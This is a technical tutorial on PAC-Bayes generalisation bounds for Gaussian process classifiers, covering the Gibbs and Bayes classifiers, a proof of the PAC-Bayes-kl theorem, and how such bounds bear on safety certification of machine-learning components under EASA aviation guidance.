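# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for Gaussian process classifiers and their use as guarantees for deployed models

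## Gaussian process classifiers and the two ways they predict

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a trained classifier's error rate on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds are one family of these limits. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in the formula, which are called the "prior" and "posterior" after the terms in Bayesian statistics. The bound starts with the classifier's error on its training examples and adds an allowance for how far training moved the classifier from the prior.

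Gaussian process classifiers suit this kind of bound unusually well. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) gives an explicit formula for every term in the bound and evaluates the result on handwritten digits. The version of the classifier that Seeger analysed first comes from *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998). The general method is still in use, for example in *RAVEN* (2025), a system for validating candidate exoplanets.

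The task throughout is binary classification. The training sample S consists of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label tᵢ of +1 or −1. In Seeger's experiments, each input is a scanned digit shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, giving 64 numbers, and the label distinguishes twos from threes.

### A probability distribution over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Unlike a linear classifier, it has no fixed list of weights for training to adjust. A mean function and a covariance function determine the distribution completely. For classification, the mean function is usually zero, which is reasonable when both classes are equally common. The covariance function, or kernel, K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

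Although a GP is infinite-dimensional, the calculations need only an ordinary Gaussian distribution of n + 1 dimensions, because training involves the function's values at n inputs and a prediction involves one more. The covariance matrix of this distribution comes from evaluating the kernel at every pair of inputs. Seeger's thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Process Models* (2003), states that a formula can serve as a kernel only if every covariance matrix it produces is positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of function values has a negative variance. A matching GP exists for every kernel that meets this condition.

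The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

K(x, x′) = C exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Here C is the prior variance of the function at any input, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the function's values stay similar. (Seeger uses a parameter w instead, with ℓ² = d/w for inputs of d dimensions.) The function's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales, and 0.01 at three.

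The kernel encodes the assumption that inputs close together tend to belong to the same class, and the length scale ℓ sets how close they must be. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) work out the extremes in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. As ℓ shrinks towards zero, the function's values at different inputs become independent, so a training example carries no information about its neighbours. As ℓ grows without limit, the function becomes constant and cannot separate the classes. Other kernels encode other assumptions. Williams and Barber give each input dimension its own length scale, so irrelevant dimensions need not affect the predictions.

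### From function values to class probabilities

A draw from the GP is a real-valued function f, but a classifier needs labels. The logistic function, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), connects the two by mapping any real number to a probability between 0 and 1. The model takes s(f(x)) as the probability that x has label +1, so f(x) = 0 gives 50%, f(x) = 1 gives 73%, and f(x) = 3 gives 95%. Since s(−u) = 1 − s(u), the probability of label t, where t is +1 or −1, is s(t f(x)), and the more likely label is the sign of f(x). Statisticians call f the latent function because the data contain only labels, not the values of f.

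In a classifier, C controls how far the class probabilities tend to be from 50% before training. With C = 0.01, the function is rarely more than 0.2 from zero, so nearly all class probabilities lie between 45% and 55%. With C = 100, about three quarters of them lie below 5% or above 95%, so choosing a large C amounts to assuming in advance that the classes are cleanly separable.

### Why training needs an approximation

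Bayesian training would apply Bayes' rule to the latent values at the n training inputs, f₁ to fₙ, written together as f_S. With K_S for the kernel matrix of those inputs, and N(0, K_S) for the Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_S, the exact posterior is

P(f_S | S) ∝ N(f_S | 0, K_S) × s(t₁f₁) × … × s(tₙfₙ).

In regression with Gaussian noise, every factor in the corresponding product is Gaussian, so the product is Gaussian too and can be computed with matrix algebra. Logistic factors are not Gaussian, and turning the product into a probability distribution then takes an n-dimensional integral with no closed form, as does every prediction from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling methods, gets arbitrarily close to the exact answer if it runs long enough, but it can be very slow. Nickisch and Rasmussen use it as the gold standard for judging faster methods.

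Fortunately the exact posterior has a convenient shape. The logarithm of the logistic function is concave, so the posterior has a single peak, and a Gaussian is a sensible stand-in for it. The usual methods all replace the exact posterior on the training values by a Gaussian,

Q(f_S) = N(f_S | K_S α, Σ),

and differ in how they choose the n numbers in α and the n-by-n covariance matrix Σ.

The Laplace approximation uses Newton's method to find the peak of the exact posterior and centres a Gaussian there, with a spread that matches the curvature. Expectation propagation replaces each logistic factor with a Gaussian one and adjusts these factors in turn until the mean and variance at every training input match what the exact factor there would give. Sparse methods base the approximation on a small set of k points instead of all n, which reduces the computation needed for training from the order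 of n³ to the order of nk². When k is a tenth of n, as in Seeger's experiments, this is about a hundredfold reduction. Variational inference searches for the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the discrepancy between two distributions) to the exact posterior. It combines easily with sparse methods, and *RAVEN* uses the two together.

The choice of approximation affects how closely Q matches the exact posterior. In a toy problem with two training examples, Nickisch and Rasmussen found a divergence of 0.557 for the Laplace approximation and 0.118 for expectation propagation, which equalled the best possible Gaussian to three decimal places. Laplace can do badly because it centres Q on the posterior's peak, which can lie far from the mean when the posterior is skewed. They concluded that expectation propagation is almost always preferable unless computing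 time is very short. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) still lists Laplace, variational inference and expectation propagation as the standard tools, although it avoids them by converting the labels into regression targets.

### The mean and variance at a new input

Once Q is in place on the training values, no second approximation is necessary. Given those values, the prior already determines how f behaves everywhere else, and averaging over Q leaves a Gaussian at every new input x. Write k(x) for the list of n kernel values between x and the training inputs. The mean and variance of f(x) are then

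μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ α

σ²(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ M k(x), where M = K_S⁻¹ − K_S⁻¹ Σ K_S⁻¹.

The mean is a weighted sum over the training examples, with nearby examples counting most. Under the Laplace approximation, the weight αᵢ is the label tᵢ times the probability that the fitted function assigns to the wrong label, so an example that the function fits well contributes almost nothing.

The variance is its prior value, K(x, x), which equals C for the RBF kernel, minus a second term that gives the reduction due to the training data.

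With C = 1 and a single training input labelled +1, training changes the latent function only slightly, and mostly near that input. Before training, the latent value there has mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace approximation puts the peak of the posterior at 0.40 and reduces the variance to 0.81. At a new input one length scale away, k(x) is 0.61, which gives a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 0.93. Many length scales away, k(x) is almost zero, so the mean and variance stay close to their prior values of 0 and 1.

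### The Gibbs classifier and the Bayes classifier

Training has now produced a distribution over functions, and there is more than one way to get a label out of it.

The Bayes classifier is deterministic and labels each input x with the sign of the posterior mean, sgn μ(x). Two other rules are to let all the functions in Q vote with their signs, or to choose the label with the higher average probability. For a Gaussian posterior, both give the same label as sgn μ(x) because a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean.

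The Gibbs classifier draws a function at random from Q and outputs that function's sign at x. It draws a new function independently for each prediction, so it may label the same input differently on two occasions. In practice, it is enough to draw the function's value at x from the Gaussian with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x).

Few people would choose to deploy the Gibbs classifier, which makes randomised predictions. Its importance is theoretical, since Seeger's theorem bounds its error directly and gives a bound twice as large for the Bayes classifier.

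The probability that the Gibbs classifier errs at a given input has a short formula. Write the random draw as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. If the true label is +1, the classifier errs when μ + σz is negative, that is, when z falls below −μ/σ. If the true label is −1, the sign of μ reverses. Both cases fit into

Gibbs error at (x, t) = Φ(−t μ(x)/σ(x)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

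Suppose that μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5 at an input whose true label is +1. Then μ/σ = 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.414, so the Gibbs classifier errs there with probability Φ(−1.414), or about 7.9%. The Bayes classifier outputs +1, which is correct, so its error is 0. The table repeats this calculation with other numbers.

| Mean μ | Variance σ² | True label | Gibbs error | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 7.9% | 0% |
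| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 92.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | +1 | 30.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +1 | 44.4% | 0% |

The Bayes classifier's predictions don't depend on the variance, while the Gibbs classifier's depend on it as much as on the mean. Far from all training data, μ approaches 0 and σ² approaches C, so the Gibbs classifier's error approaches 50% whatever the label. The variance also takes more computation than the mean. With the Laplace approximation, computing the mean takes on the order of n operations per input, and computing the variance takes on the order of n².

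The Gibbs error is different from the model's predicted class probability, though the two are easily confused. At μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, averaging s(f(x)) over the posterior gives label +1 a probability of about 71%, yet the Gibbs classifier outputs +1 in 92% of its draws. The two figures differ because the predicted probability includes label noise as well as uncertainty about f, while the Gibbs classifier uses only the sign of its draw, which leaves out label noise.

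### Risk, sampling and the confidence parameter

Averaging the Gibbs error over inputs gives the two quantities that a PAC-Bayes bound connects. The empirical Gibbs risk is the average over the n training examples,

R_S(Q) = (1/n) × [Φ(−t₁μ(x₁)/σ(x₁)) + … + Φ(−tₙμ(xₙ)/σ(xₙ))].

The empirical Gibbs risk is the Gibbs classifier's average probability of error on the training examples, which we can compute with the formula for Φ, without random draws. The Gibbs risk R(Q) is the same average taken over the unknown distribution that generates both training examples and new ones, so it is the probability that the Gibbs classifier errs on a new example. We can't compute R(Q) directly because the distribution is unknown, so the PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit instead.

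Training examples are informative about new ones only if the two have something in common. The standard assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Successive frames of a video are not independent. If a clinic replaces its scanner halfway through collecting images, the distribution changes.

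Even under this assumption, the sample S might by chance contain only easy examples, which would make R_S(Q) much lower than R(Q). No method that uses only S can rule this out, so a bound comes with a confidence parameter δ, the largest allowed probability of drawing a sample on which the bound is false. Seeger sets δ = 0.01. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives an example in which, with probability at least 0.99 over the draw of the sample, the risk of error on new examples is at most 0.12.

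### "Prior" and "posterior" in the PAC-Bayes sense

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior. PAC-Bayes uses the same terms without most of these requirements. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, describe the prior P as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use. The posterior Q can be any distribution that training produces, whether or not it follows from P by Bayes' rule.

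This freedom makes a guarantee possible for GP classifiers, whose exact posterior cannot be computed. Q can be the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation or a sparse method. A crude approximation or a badly chosen kernel may make the bound larger, but neither can make it invalid. Seeger separates the Bayesian assumptions about smoothness and label noise, which are used to build the classifier, from those behind the guarantee, which assumes only that the data are sampled i.i.d. from some distribution. The theorem's one strict condition on the prior P is that it must not depend on the examples in S, so the kernel parameters C and ℓ must not depend on them either.

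## What a safety assessor needs from a bound

A safety assessor deciding whether a classifier may go into use needs to know how often it will be wrong once deployed. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) argues that a GP classifier needs a separate bound on its error, because the uncertainty it attaches to its predictions supports no conclusion about its performance on unseen data. The team, from the industrial company Bosch, sees the lack of good performance guarantees as an obstacle to using GPs in safety-critical applications.

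### How a model's own probabilities go wrong

The probabilities from a GP classifier depend on its prior, so they are reliable only if the prior suits the data. Under the prior with the RBF kernel and C = 100, most inputs have a clear label. Suppose the training data contain a single example, labelled +1. Exact Bayesian inference then gives a 92% probability that another example at the same input has label +1. If specialists disagree about that input and the two labels are equally likely, the correct probability is 50%, and the error comes entirely from the prior's assumption about label noise.

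More data would expose that error, because conflicting labels would turn up at the same input, but other errors remain however much data is added. For example, a kernel with a very long length scale makes the latent function nearly constant. If all 900 training examples from one region are labelled +1 and all 100 from another are labelled −1, the model puts the probability of label +1 at about 90% in both regions. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would only reduce the model's uncertainty about that 90%.

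Developers can try to avoid a bad kernel by choosing its parameters to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the training labels. Reeb and colleagues note that this often leads to overfitting when there are many parameters. Averaging over the parameters instead reduces the risk, but it takes too long to compute and still has no safety guarantee.

### Bayesian assumptions and PAC assumptions

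Much of the earlier theory of Bayesian learning assumed that the data come from the model's own family of distributions, or from one close to it. According to Seeger, the error estimates from such analyses are often close to the error measured on independent test data. They can't guarantee an upper limit on the error, though, because they depend on an assumption that may not hold.

Seeger's guarantee relies only on the PAC assumption of an i.i.d. training sample from a completely unknown distribution. The Bayesian assumptions used to build the classifier still affect the size of the bound, which is small when they match the data well and usually too large to be useful when they are badly wrong.

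In the example with 900 positive and 100 negative labels, the classifier outputs +1 everywhere and misclassifies 10% of the training examples. With C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the PAC-Bayes bound on its Gibbs risk is 15.5%. If the labels occur in the same ratio in the population, the true risk is 10%, so the bound is correct despite the unsuitable kernel. However, it bounds only the average error and doesn't show that all the errors lie in one region.

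To rely on a PAC-Bayes bound, an assessor has to check how the developer collected the examples and whether they fixed the prior before looking at them, but doesn't have to agree that the kernel is realistic. Seeger mentions that conditions weaker than i.i.d. sampling can also work, but every such guarantee needs some condition on the sampling.

### Why bounds over a whole class of functions fail for GPs

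PAC-Bayes bounds are not the only ones that need just the PAC assumptions. Older bounds, which go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, limit the gap between training error and true error for every function in a class at once. They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, gives a typical version in its guidance on machine learning:

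gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

A linear classifier on Seeger's digit images, each represented by 64 numbers, has a VC dimension of 65. With n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula limits the gap to 26 percentage points, which is already too loose to be very useful.

The formula gives no bound for a GP with the RBF kernel, because the VC dimension is infinite. For any finite set of distinct inputs and any labels on them, the prior allows a function whose signs match the labels. Even if we set d equal to n, the gap would be 83 points. This is why Reeb and colleagues call uniform bounds meaningless for GPs.

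The uniform bound fails because it has to hold even for what Seeger calls a "maximally malicious" algorithm, which uses the true distribution to pick the worst function with a given training error. Tighter mathematics wouldn't fix this, because no useful bound can cover every function in the class. Given the training inputs and a million others, the prior allows some function that labels every training example correctly and all the others wrongly.

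A PAC-Bayes bound also holds for every posterior at once, but its size depends on the posterior that training produced. The bound grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A posterior concentrated on the malicious function would be extremely far from any reasonable prior, so its bound would be close to 100%. A posterior that fits the data while staying close to the prior can have a small bound.

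### What aviation regulators ask for

In aviation, a regulator has explicitly asked for generalisation bounds. Engineers can trace each part of conventional aircraft software back to a written requirement. They can't do this with a trained model because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to a report for EASA quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). EASA responded with "learning assurance", a set of objectives covering the data, the training and the checks on the finished model.

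Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", where the applicant is the organisation seeking approval. The accompanying text describes a bound as a statement that the gap between training error and operational error is below a tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ, taken over possible data sets of a fixed size. A PAC-Bayes certificate has essentially this form.

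EASA's scheme requires testing as well as a bound. Under objective LM-09, the applicant measures performance on a separate test set and explains any divergence from the figures used for the bound. Under LM-14, the applicant uses the test set to verify the bound itself. EASA also requires complete and representative data before any bound is derived. The applicant sets the acceptable levels for the performance measures, since these levels depend on the use.

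EASA acknowledges that LM-04 is difficult to meet, because bounds for large models are often too large unless the amount of training data is unreasonable. This finding comes from the 2020 report of CoDANN, its joint project with the company Daedalean on design assurance for neural networks. In the meantime, EASA suggests computing bounds from the test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

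For a later EASA research project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several bounds on aviation tasks (*MLEAP*, 2024). They found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, and recommend supplementing them with hypothesis tests, simulation and other analyses. These findings concern neural networks, so they don't settle how tight a bound for a GP classifier can be, but they do suggest that a tight bound for a smaller model would give an applicant evidence that developers of deep networks often lack.

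Issue 02 is not binding, and its foreword says that it isn't definitive guidance. EASA is now drafting formal rules, and in November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step, with a second planned for 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for particular aviation domains. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists how an applicant has verified generalisation among the questions that regulators could ask.

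*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a very large input space. A PAC-Bayes bound has a similar limitation, since it limits how often the classifier errs but doesn't identify any input on which the classifier is certain to be right. An assessor who needs correct behaviour at every input in some region needs formal verification, which tries to prove this mathematically.

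### Required failure rates and available samples

Even where an average error rate is the right quantity, the required rate may be far lower than any sample can support. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation requirement that a critical function such as flight control have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation.

With no training errors, a PAC-Bayes bound is roughly the KL divergence plus a confidence term, divided by the number of training examples, n. For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the confidence term is 9.6 nats. Even if the KL divergence were zero, meaning that the prior already classified every training example correctly and training changed nothing, the bound would be 0.19%. The table shows how many examples are needed for lower bounds, with δ = 0.01 and no training errors.

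| Error limit to certify | Examples needed, KL = 0 | Examples needed, KL = 100 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 860 | 10,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 111,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.5 million | 115 million |
| 1 in a billion | 17 billion | 118 billion |

These are limits per decision, while the aviation requirement is per hour. If a classifier makes one decision an hour and every error causes a failure, the last row applies directly. Collecting 17 billion examples at one an hour would take about two million years. A classifier that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, and would need about 77 trillion examples even with a KL divergence of zero.

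The assumption of no training errors is hard to satisfy. The bound cannot be lower than the empirical Gibbs risk. Because the Gibbs classifier draws its functions at random, its probability of error at a single training example is below one in a million only if the posterior mean there is on the correct side of zero by at least 4.75 standard deviations.

A better theorem would help only a little. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.09% has a 1% chance of making no errors on 5,000 independent examples, so no method that relies only on i.i.d. sampling, including held-out testing, can exclude that rate at δ = 0.01. Certifying much lower rates from the same number of examples requires extra assumptions. For instance, Levy and Perl propose a method for regulators that assumes certain confidence scores of a neural network follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. They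 acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold in every domain.

Reducing δ, by contrast, adds relatively little to the number of examples required. When the KL divergence is 100 nats, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the requirement in the fourth row from 115 million examples to 124 million. An assessor should ask for a much smaller δ when a bound is used to certify an error rate of one in a million, because it makes little sense to accept a 1% chance that such a certificate is false.

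Given these numbers, a PAC-Bayes bound cannot be the sole evidence for a flight-critical function, but it could be for a component whose errors the rest of the system can tolerate. For example, one system that Galibert and colleagues studied helps inspectors find damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. A few thousand examples could be enough to establish the corresponding 5% error limit if the classifier makes few training errors.

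### Stating a complete claim

A bare figure such as "error below 5%" leaves out most of what an assessor has to check. Suppose that a clinic trains a GP classifier to detect a disease on 5,000 scans, with an empirical Gibbs risk of 1%, a KL divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.01. The bound is then 4.7%, and a complete claim would read as follows:

*We fixed the prior before looking at any of the 5,000 scans, which we drew independently from the patients referred to this clinic. With probability at least 99% over the draw of those scans, the Gibbs classifier trained on them mislabels at most 4.7% of new scans from the same source.*

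The 99% describes the procedure. If many clinics followed it, each with its own sample, we would expect at most 1% of them to get a false bound. It is not the probability that this particular classifier meets its limit. The claim also does not establish that 4.7% is acceptable. Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide that in advance, and they find that no major AI framework has yet quantified acceptable risk.

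| Part of the claim | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The Gibbs classifier | A reader may apply the 4.7% to the Bayes classifier, whose bound is 9.4% |
| Loss | The share of wrong labels, with both kinds of error counted equally | If 1% of patients have the disease, a classifier that misses every case has an error of only 1% |
| Distribution | Scans of patients referred to this clinic | A reader may apply the bound to another clinic or a new scanner, which it doesn't cover |
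| Sample size n | 5,000 independently drawn scans | Repeated scans of the same patients may inflate the count |
| Confidence parameter δ | 0.01 | A reader can't tell how often the procedure may produce a false bound |
| Prior | A zero-mean GP with a stated kernel, fixed before anyone looked at the 5,000 scans | The developer may have tuned the kernel on the same scans, which invalidates the figure |

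## The theorem and its proof

The clinic's figure of 4.7% comes from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. Fix a GP prior P and a confidence parameter δ, then draw n i.i.d. examples from any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(R_S(Q) || R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The left side compares the empirical Gibbs risk with the true Gibbs risk. It uses the binary kl, the divergence between two coins with biases q and p:

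kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero when p = q and increases as p moves away from q in either direction. The right side limits how far apart the two risks can be.

For the clinic, the KL divergence is 100 nats. The logarithm adds 9.56 nats, of which ln(1/δ) contributes 4.61 and ln(2√n) 4.95. Dividing the total by 5,000 gives 0.0219. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(0.01||p) is at most 0.0219, which is 4.66%. The smallest such p, 0.04%, is a lower limit on the true risk, and both limits hold together with 99% confidence.

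The gap the budget allows depends on the empirical risk. With a budget of 0.0219, the upper limit is 2.2% if the empirical risk is zero and 40.1% if it is 30%. The second gap is much wider because error counts fluctuate more when errors are common.

### The order of the choices

The developer fixes the prior P, then draws the sample, and then chooses the posterior Q. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, follow the same order, stating that for any prior, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all posteriors. Equivalently, *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* states that the probability that at least one posterior violates the inequality is at most δ.

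A weaker theorem that held with probability 1 − δ for each fixed Q separately would give no guarantee for a trained classifier. Each posterior could have its own small set of misleading samples, so almost every sample might be misleading about some posterior. Training makes this worse because it favours posteriors with low training error, including those whose error is low by chance.

For a given prior and data distribution, the PAC-Bayes inequality holds for all posteriors at once, except on a single set of samples with total probability at most δ. A developer can therefore train with the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and a sparse method, compute a bound for each, and report the lowest without changing δ. The same does not hold for trying several kernels, because each kernel defines a different prior. The theorem also requires a sample size fixed in advance, though time-uniform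 versions remove this restriction.

### The error count of a single function

The proof below follows Seeger's, except for one sharper step from a later paper. It starts with a single function f, chosen without looking at the sample.

Let p be the probability that the sign of f is wrong on a new example, and let k be the number of errors that f makes on the n training examples. Because the examples are i.i.d., k has a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability p.

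The proof measures the discrepancy between the training error k/n and the true error p by

exp(n kl(k/n || p)).

This equals 1 if the training error and true error are equal, and grows very quickly as they move apart. With n = 5,000, a true error of 5% and a training error of 1%, it exceeds 10⁵³. But such a sample is so improbable that it adds little to the average over samples.

To find that average, we multiply the discrepancy for each k by the probability of k errors and add up the results. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k examples out of n, the two factors are

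C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

The powers of p and 1 − p cancel, so the average is the sum, over k from 0 to n, of

C(n, k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The unknown error rate p has disappeared, so the average is the same for every function whose true error is strictly between 0 and 1. (If the true error is exactly 0 or 1, the discrepancy is always 1.)

Each term in the sum is the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. No term can exceed 1, and there are n + 1 of them, so the sum is at most n + 1. For n = 2, the terms are 1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5.

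The bound of n + 1 is loose because most of the terms are far below 1. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) uses Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the sum is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) notes that a numerical check confirms the bound for smaller n. For n = 5,000, the sum is about 89, compared with 141 for 2√n and 5,001 for n + 1.

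### From one function to every posterior

**Averaging over the prior.** The limit of 2√n holds for every function, so it also holds on average when we draw f from P. Write D(f) for the binary kl between the training error and the true error of f, and E_P for an average over functions drawn from P. For each sample S, define

Z(S) = E_P[exp(n D(f))].

Since P does not depend on the sample, we can average over samples and functions in either order. The average of Z(S) over samples is therefore at most 2√n.

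**Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity with average m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ, since otherwise those large values alone would push the average above m. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Z(S) ≤ 2√n/δ.

For the clinic, the average of Z(S) is at most 141, so Z(S) is at most 14,142 on at least 99% of samples. The natural logarithm of 14,142 is the 9.56 nats in the budget. Z(S) does not depend on the posterior Q, so the same set of good samples works for every Q.

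**Change of measure.** We now need to get from an average over P to an average over Q. For any function g of f, provided the averages exist,

E_Q[g(f)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp(g(f))].

To prove this, let T be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(g(f)). Substituting its density into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q||T) = KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp(g(f))] − E_Q[g(f)].

The inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative. Alquier credits the result to Kullback for finite sets of functions and to Donsker and Varadhan in the general case.

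As a finite example, suppose that P gives equal probability to a million functions and training puts all of Q on one of them. The KL divergence is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The same term appears in the older union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the functions. The KL divergence is smaller when Q is spread over many functions, and the inequality still makes sense for a GP, where there are infinitely many functions and each has probability zero.

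Setting g(f) = n D(f) and using the limit on Z(S), we get

n E_Q[D(f)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The last line bounds the average of the binary kl over functions drawn from Q, but the theorem bounds the binary kl between the average training error and the average true error. The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so by Jensen's inequality the kl of the averages is at most the average of the kl. For example, let Q give equal weight to two functions, one with a training error of 0% and a true error of 2%, and the other with a training error of 2% and a true error of 4%. The average kl is 0.0133, while the kl between the average errors, 1% and 3%, is 0.0092.

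The average training error over Q is R_S(Q), and the average true error is R(Q). Dividing by n therefore gives the theorem.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

We use independence when we treat the error count as binomial. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* similarly notes that the general inequality in a related theorem holds without independence, but that computing a number from it may require i.i.d. data. If the clinic's 5,000 scans were 500 different scans, each stored ten times, errors would come in groups of ten and the correct sample size would be 500. With the same empirical risk and KL divergence, the bound would rise from 4.7% to 23%.

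The binomial step also relies on each prediction being either right or wrong. Maurer extends it to any loss between 0 and 1 by showing that replacing such a loss with a coin toss of the same mean cannot reduce the average discrepancy. The clinic could then bound its average loss when a missed disease counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.1. The extension does not cover unbounded losses such as squared error, where a rare example can dominate the true average without appearing in the sample.

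The proof swaps the average over samples with the average over functions, which requires a prior independent of the data. If the clinic chose its prior after training by copying the posterior, the KL divergence would be zero and the formula would give 1.7%. The theorem would not guarantee that figure, because the bound on the average of Z(S) does not apply to a prior that changes with the sample.

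The proof does not use the VC dimension, so the theorem still holds for a GP with the RBF kernel. Applying it to GPs requires only the empirical Gibbs risk and KL(Q||P), which Seeger reduces to a divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians.

### From McAllester to Maurer

David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s, initially for countable sets of functions. His 1999 theorem covers general sets. As Alquier states it, the bound is

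R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √{[KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8] / (2n − 1)}.

McAllester's bound would give the clinic a maximum error rate of 12.6%. His proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded loss but doesn't account for how little error counts vary when errors are rare. In 2001, John Langford and Seeger used the binomial distribution instead, which led to a bound based on the binary kl divergence. Seeger's 2002 report simplified the proof and gave a bound containing the term ln((n + 1)/δ). That version gives 4.75%, and replacing n + 1 with Maurer's 2√n reduces it to 4.66%.

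Most of the improvement came from the binary kl. Maurer calls his own contribution "not spectacular", but its effect on the confidence parameter is more noticeable. With n = 10,000, his theorem gives the same bound as an earlier version but reduces the failure probability from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

### The square-root form and other closed formulas

The binary kl has no inverse in closed form. A computer finds the inverse easily, but a formula makes it easier to see how the bound behaves, and many papers use a looser version for this reason. The usual one comes from Pinsker's inequality,

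kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

For fixed q, the derivative of kl(q||p) with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this derivative is at least 4(p − q) when p is above q. Integrating from q to p gives kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p − q)², because kl(q||q) = 0. The case of p below q is similar.

Write B for the whole budget on the right side of the theorem. Pinsker's inequality turns the theorem into

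R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √(B/2).

For the clinic, this gives 1% plus 10.5 percentage points, or 11.5%, about two and a half times the bound from the binary kl. The bound is looser because Pinsker's inequality replaces p(1 − p) with 1/4. At an error rate of 5%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so the inequality greatly underestimates how quickly the kl grows.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derive two tighter closed formulas. The first reduces a term 2B in an earlier result by Tolstikhin and Seldin to B. The second adds a factor of 1 − r to a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, where r is the empirical Gibbs risk. The table gives the formulas' values at the clinic's budget of 0.0219, for the clinic's empirical risk of 1% and for a much less accurate classifier.

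| Method | Upper limit on R(Q) | r = 1% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical inverse of kl | No closed formula | 4.66% | 40.07% |
| Pinsker | r + √(B/2) | 11.47% | 40.47% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | r + 2B + √(2rB) | 7.48% | 45.85% |
| Its 2025 refinement | r + B + √(2rB) | 5.28% | 43.66% |
| Refined Pinsker | (√(r + B/2) + √(B/2))² | 6.22% | 43.86% |
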